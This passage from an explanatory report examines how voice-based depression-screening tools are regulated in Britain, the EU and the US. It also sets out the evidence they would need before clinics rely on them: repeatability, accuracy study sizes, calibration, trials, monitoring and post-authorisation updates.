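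The draft also creates a faster route for devices already approved by regulators in Australia, Canada or the United States. A US De Novo grant for a voice tool could therefore lead fairly quickly to sales in Britain. More than 90% of devices now reach the British market with an EU CE mark, and the UK government (2026) consulted until 10 April 2026 on accepting those marks indefinitely. If it does, British patients would mostly depend on the judgement of EU notified bodies.

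Larger changes are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the government tabled amendments to its Health Bill that would support a future licensing system for medical devices (Healthcare Today, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*, 2026). The same month, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out recommendations for a new regulatory framework. The MHRA's project on digital mental health continues until autumn 2028.

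Approval as a medical device does not mean the NHS will use a tool. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) may review a product's clinical and economic evidence and advise the health service on using it. We have not checked whether NICE has assessed a voice-based depression tool. A tool for screening all adults would face a further obstacle because the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend screening all adults for depression by any method.

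### Authorised tools outside the United States

The official device registers of the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, China, Australia and Canada have also not been checked for voice-based depression tools, so authorised products may exist in any of these markets.

Regulators from all of these places belong to the IMDRF, so, as a rough guide, they might follow its framework and view a depression detector as software that informs a serious diagnosis. The actual class depends on national law and can differ considerably, as it does between Great Britain and the EU.

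A clinic that wants to check a product can search Australia's Register of Therapeutic Goods, Canada's Medical Devices Active Licence Listing or the equivalent elsewhere. Finding the product's name is not enough, because the company may have registered a different version or a narrower use. The entry or its supporting documents should show the class and the intended use, including whether the software detects depression, measures its severity or only records speech. Registration does not always mean approval. In Great Britain, for example, the maker of a class I device certifies the product itself and then registers it with the MHRA.

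| Jurisdiction | Legal test | Likely class | Evidence demanded | Authorised voice tools for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intended use; analysing sound rules out the decision-support exemption | II, through De Novo | Accuracy against a reference diagnosis, software testing and usability | None apparent in early December 2026 |
| European Union and Northern Ireland | Medical purpose, and more than storing, sending or looking up data | IIb for diagnosis; IIa arguable for a prompt | Clinical evaluation reviewed by a notified body; a new clinical study is not always compulsory | Not checked |
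| Great Britain | Medical purpose and high functionality | IIa if clinicians rely on the score; otherwise I | Outside approval for IIa; self-certification for I, with evidence that clinicians don't rely on the score | Not checked |
| Japan | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| South Korea | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| China | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
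| Australia | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Canada | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

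## The evidence needed before diagnosis or treatment relies on a voice score

A voice tool can legally reach the market, as a wellness app or a self-certified device, before anyone outside the company has tested it on patients. A clinic needs more evidence before it relies on the score. The steps below run roughly from least to most expensive, so if a tool fails early, no money is spent on the later steps.

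### Locking the model and checking that it repeats

Before testing starts, the developer has to lock the model, including its weights, audio clean-up, minimum recording length, thresholds and rule for returning no result. The developer then registers that version and the planned analysis. If the team changes anything after seeing test results, even a threshold, it has a new model and must test it on new people.

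The next step is to test repeatability. People with stable moods would record themselves on their own phones, a cheap laptop and the clinic's microphone, in quiet and noisy rooms, on two days in the same week. About 100 people would be enough to estimate an intraclass correlation (ICC) near 0.8 to within about 0.07.

Yawer and colleagues took an ICC of 0.75 as the standard for a clinical test, which is lower than it sounds. If scores follow a bell curve and the threshold sits at the average, the share of people whose result changes between two recordings is:

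share who switch = arccos(ICC) ÷ π

This gives 23% at an ICC of 0.75 and 14% at 0.90. A clinic that acts on a single recording should want an ICC of at least 0.90. A consistent difference between devices would also be a reason to reject the tool. If one make of phone lowered every score by 0.4 standard deviations, the tool would miss depression in that phone's owners about as often as Kintsugi's earlier model missed it in men.

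In the VOICE-DEP pilot in Spain, Zabalza-Zudaire and colleagues plan to use one microphone throughout, record each patient at a similar time of day where possible, and require at least two minutes of the patient's own speech. Those rules suit a pilot, but the results won't show how scores would behave in a clinic that follows none of them.

### Testing the patients who will use it

The main accuracy study should enrol every eligible patient consecutively, so that staff can't pick the clear cases. Each patient should record speech and have a structured clinical interview on the same day, with an interviewer who has seen neither the voice score nor the PHQ-9. VOICE-DEP meets part of this standard. Its physicians will invite patients consecutively but recruit the healthy volunteers separately, and the study has no blinding. With 25 patients and 50 volunteers, it can reliably detect only differences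 of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, equivalent to an AUC of 0.69.

The number of participants depends mainly on how many of them are depressed, because sensitivity comes only from those people:

depressed people needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a study needs about 246 participants with depression (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²). If 10% of a clinic's patients are depressed, the study needs about 2,460 participants in total. About 2,200 of them would not have depression, which is enough to estimate specificity to within 2 points.

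| Aim | Depressed people needed | Participants at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 |
| Sensitivity of 70%, within 5 points | 323 | 3,230 |
| 80% within 5 points, for men and women separately | 492 | 4,920 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% in women and 70% in men | 582 | 5,820 |
| 80% within 10 points, in a group that makes up a tenth of patients | 62 in that group | 6,200 |

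The last three rows assume that depression is equally common in every group and that half the patients are men. Clinics can reduce the totals by enrolling extra people from small groups. Recruiting 246 depressed and 246 healthy people would require a fifth as many participants as the consecutive design, but it would leave out the borderline patients on whom a tool makes most of its mistakes.

The developer should set the lowest acceptable sensitivity, the share of depressed participants the tool flags, before the study begins. If that minimum is 70% and the study includes 246 depressed participants, the tool would have to flag about 186 of them (76%) to keep the lower end of the confidence interval above 70%. A tool that flagged 71%, as Kintsugi's earlier model did against the PHQ-9, would fail. The analysis has to include everyone enrolled, even those with unusable recordings or no result.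 The tool should also fail if it misses the minimum in men, older patients or any other group large enough to judge.

### Independent teams and the PHQ-9

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) defines external validation as testing a model on participants whose data were not used to build it. A company can meet that definition by itself. Under a stricter standard, an outside team would recruit the patients, withhold the diagnoses until the scores were recorded, and publish without needing the company's permission.

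One successful test is not enough. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", since a good result holds only for the people and setting tested. Two sites with different patients and equipment seem a sensible minimum. If sensitivity falls at a new site but the AUC does not, the threshold is probably wrong for that population, and the developer can reset it and test again. If the AUC falls towards 0.5, as it did when Ishikawa and Duke tested an Italian system on other datasets, the model has failed.

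Comparing the voice tool directly with the PHQ-9 takes little extra work, because patients in the main study can fill in the questionnaire after their recording. The comparison depends on the people who test positive on only one of the two. Suppose that, against interviews, the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity of 85% and a voice tool 65%, and that their errors are unrelated. Of 246 depressed people, about 73 would then be positive only on the PHQ-9 and about 24 only on the voice tool. That result would rule out replacing the questionnaire with the voice tool. The only reason to use both would be to detect those 24 people, and the developer would have to weigh that benefit against the extra false alarms.

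The study should also check calibration, which is whether a model's predicted probabilities match how often depression occurs. Developers often train on groups in which half the people are depressed. Such a model might give a patient an 80% chance of depression, but in a clinic where one patient in ten is depressed, the true figure would be about 31%. DAM's scores are not probabilities, so someone would have to convert them before a doctor could use them to estimate a patient's chance of depression.

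### A trial of whether care improves

An accurate tool can still leave patients no better off, as happened when German general practices gave doctors and patients PHQ-9 results. A randomised trial would compare clinics or patients with and without the voice score, and measure symptoms, treatment and harms over at least six months. A third group should get a short questionnaire, to show whether any benefit comes from the voice analysis or from the extra attention. The tool fails if patients do no better with it than with the questionnaire, unless it saves a worthwhile amount of time.

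A trial testing whether voice scores improve recovery would need to be large. Suppose that doctors already recognise 50 of every 100 depressed patients, a voice prompt helps them find another 32, and treatment raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 55%. Recovery among all depressed patients would rise by about five points, from 47.5% to 52.3%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 3,400 depressed patients, or 34,000 patients in total at 10% prevalence.

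A cheaper trial would record everyone but randomise only flagged patients whom the doctor had not already recognised as depressed, and pass on the result for half of them. It would need about 340 depressed patients, which would mean recording about 10,600 people and interviewing the roughly 3,500 who were flagged. These numbers assume a generous treatment effect, and a smaller effect would require more patients.

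The FDA's advisers asked for similar evidence in November 2025, when they considered a prescription chatbot for major depression. They wanted comparison groups stronger than a waiting list, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well patients function. They also wanted developers to report how often a product missed a safety problem. A voice score is a simpler product, but developers who use one to screen for depression have the same duty to report how many suicidal patients screened negative.

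### Monitoring after release

A locked model can become less accurate as patients, phones and call software change. The easiest warning sign to track is the share of people flagged. If a clinic records 1,000 people a month and the tool usually flags 31%, chance alone would move that figure by about 3 points either way, so a faulty software update that raised it to 36% would show up within a month.

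A fall in sensitivity is much harder to notice. If the tool began to miss 10 more of every 100 depressed patients, monthly flags would drop only from 310 to 300. The company or clinic would have to interview a random sample of cleared patients to detect this. Most of those interviews would find no depression, so few companies are likely to do them unless a regulator or buyer insists.

Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should do this work. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who led the development of a therapy chatbot, said developers must run the checks and the FDA should audit the process. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies involved. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine the risk of drift before authorisation rather than leave it to later studies. The original application could reasonably include a monitoring plan that states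 what result would take the product off the market.

### Matching the evidence to the use

How much of this a tool needs depends on the harm a wrong score can do and on whether anyone would catch the mistake.

| | Prompt to ask questions | Support for a diagnosis | Changing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to test | Everyone the clinic would screen | Patients with symptoms, including anxiety and exhaustion | Patients in treatment, recorded repeatedly |
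| Independent validation | Can follow a limited release | Before release | Before release |
| Randomised trial | Before wide adoption | Of how accurately clinicians diagnose with and without the score | Of patients' health when the score guides treatment |

If a voice score only prompts a clinician to ask more questions, a locked model, repeatability tests, a prospective accuracy study with adequate subgroups and a comparison with a short questionnaire should be enough for a limited release with monitoring. A false alarm takes a few minutes of questions to resolve. A missed patient is no worse off than before, provided the clinic keeps its existing screening and doctors don't treat a negative score as reassurance. If a clinic dropped its questionnaire, the tool would have to match the questionnaire's accuracy. National screening programmes should wait for the randomised trial, because experts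 disagree about whether screening helps.

Supporting a diagnosis requires more evidence because the doctor already suspects a problem and has heard the patient's account. The score is useful only if it adds information. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same recorded interviews, showing the voice score to a random half of the clinicians, and comparing both groups' diagnoses with an expert panel's. If the clinicians who saw the score did no better, the tool would have failed even if its AUC was good. They might also do worse, by trusting a high score in an anxious patient who isn't depressed.

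Using a voice score to change treatment requires every step of evidence, including a trial that measures the effect on patients' health. A falsely improved score could lead a doctor to stop a drug that is working, and a falsely worse one could lead to a higher dose with more side effects. An interview may not follow to correct the error. The developer would also need repeated recordings alongside blinded clinical ratings to show that a change in one patient's score reflects a real change in their depression.

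The FDA's advisers reasoned similarly about chatbots. They saw more risk in over-the-counter than in prescribed use, still more when software diagnosed and treated people without a clinician, and the most when it did so for several conditions.

### What the reporting and appraisal standards add

Several published standards help readers find out whether a study met these requirements. Most are checklists for reporting, and each covers a different stage.

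| Standard | Covers | Most useful for a voice tool |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | Whether the test group was separate and represented the intended patients |
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of a diagnostic AI test | Comparison of the score with an interview diagnosis |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging a prediction study's quality, bias and relevance | Leakage, blinding, sample size and calibration |
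| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real patients | How clinicians respond to the score, and what goes wrong |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | How staff used the tool, the skills they needed and the errors it made |

*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) explains that STARD-AI was needed because much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without reporting rules designed for AI, which made studies hard to judge and compare. The guideline came out on 15 September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. TRIPOD+AI, a separate reporting guideline, has 27 items and applies to simple statistical models as well as neural networks.

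DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI deal with people using the software. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review of cancer treatment, recommends that researchers start recording how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice before they have established its accuracy. A small study of this kind would suit prompts based on a voice score, because a trial of 10,000 patients would waste money if doctors ignored nine prompts in ten.

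PROBAST+AI is for judging studies, and its questions are the most demanding. Sixteen cover how developers built a model, and 18 cover how researchers tested it. The separation helps clinics because a company may keep its training methods secret and still publish a test that outsiders can judge. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a systematic review, has already applied PROBAST+AI to models that analyse voice.

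Mazur and colleagues' study of Kintsugi's earlier model would get mixed ratings on PROBAST+AI. The timing was good because participants filled in the PHQ-9 and spoke in the same session. But the tool also assesses whether exclusions left a representative group, and only 17% of the people who enrolled were included in the analysis. Maran and colleagues' reviewers used a checklist designed for conventional tests, and a question about data leakage would have helped them.

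Completing a reporting checklist doesn't make a study good. A company could satisfy the relevant item by stating that it chose its threshold on the test data, though readers would then at least know to discount the result.

### Updating a model after authorisation

Companies will want to improve a model once it is on sale, but every improvement changes the locked version. In the United States they can use a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan as part of the original application, whether that is a 510(k), a De Novo request or a premarket approval application.

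According to FDA slides, a plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. A voice company might describe a retrained model with a separate threshold for men. Its protocol could require a test on 246 depressed men whose recordings were not used to develop the model, and allow release only if sensitivity rose and no other group's results got worse by more than 3 points. The impact assessment would estimate how many more healthy men the tool would flag and how that would affect clinics.

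The plan limits how a tool can keep learning. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that even a planned update needs a new application if it fails the plan's acceptance criteria.

A company may retrain a voice tool on recordings from its own customers. If it then tests the update on the same patients, the model can recognise their voices. Yeh and colleagues designed their overlap experiment to imitate this situation, which they call repeated diagnosis. A plan would therefore have to require testing each update on patients who are new to the product.

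Model updates can also make it harder for a clinic to monitor patients. A patient's score may jump between two visits because the software changed. The company could rescore the old recordings with the new version, but only if it had kept them, and many patients would rather it deleted them.

### Whether the bar is too high

Grace Chang's company, Kintsugi, closed before it could apply for authorisation. Her argument against the regulatory process would apply even more strongly to the full sequence above, because depressed patients go undetected while start-ups run out of money.

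The strength of the argument depends on which evidence is expensive. If each interview cost $300, including the interviewer's time and a payment to the patient, the 2,460 interviews in the main accuracy study would cost about $740,000, a small part of the $16 million or more that Chang said Kintsugi had spent on the process. The repeatability study would cost far less. The randomised trial would cost the most, and a company selling only a prompt could postpone it.

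Delay also harms patients less than the argument implies. A clinic that wants to find more depressed patients can use the PHQ-2 or PHQ-9 today, and both are more accurate than the voice tools tested on large groups. While they wait, patients lose only whatever benefit a voice tool would offer over a questionnaire. Chang would reply that few clinics use the questionnaire, which is a fair point about clinics whose staff have no time to hand out forms. Those clinics may also have no time to follow up false alarms.

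The FDA could stage authorisation, allowing a narrow use based on accuracy data and requiring stronger evidence before the company could claim more. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics favours a version of this, which fits the difference between prompting further assessment and making a diagnosis. Abrams, who thinks the FDA already approves products before examining their problems, warned that if it authorised a product that works without a clinician, the company could use the authorisation to defend itself against people it had harmed. Diana Zuckerman of NCHR doubted that the understaffed agency could monitor products that change often. Making authorisation lapse unless the company finished its studies on time would partly address these objections, though a start-up with paying customers would press hard for extensions.

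If the FDA authorised a tool on less evidence, the company might still fail later because insurers refused to pay. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal research agency, told the same meeting that insurers now expect evidence from ordinary care as well as from randomised trials.

If ten companies shared one test set of 2,460 recordings and interviews, each would pay a tenth of the cost. Amador called for shared testing facilities, and Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted the FDA to require interfaces through which outside researchers could test a product. Bhalla and colleagues have built a public benchmark for research, but its depression test set is so small that the margin of error around the best model's AUC runs from 0.47 to 0.82, and its labels come from questionnaires. They also had to replace the official split of a COVID-19 dataset in the benchmark because some speakers appeared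 in both the training and the test data.

A larger shared set of recordings would need a trustworthy organisation to hold it and run the companies' models on a closed server, since voices can identify people and companies would tune their products to any recordings they could download. The organisation would also have to limit how often each company could test its tool. Companies would have to agree on what people say in the recordings, because a tool that analyses answers to "How was your day?" can't use recordings of a medical consultation. Even then, a shared set could not show how well a tool works in a particular clinic.

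Public money could pay for the steps that companies can't afford. Patricia Arean, a former division director at NIMH, proposed phased funding so that tools shown to be safe and valid can expand faster, and Abrams wanted Congress to pay for research to reduce the industry's influence. One objection is that taxpayers would carry the risk while investors kept the profit. A funder could require recipients to publish every result and give access to the test data, which would also help competitors.

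An objection that is harder to answer is that the same money could pay for treatment. Where patients already wait months for therapy, a health service might do more good by hiring therapists than by finding more patients. Public funding makes most sense for the shared test set and one well-designed trial of voice prompts, because the results would be useful even if every tool failed.
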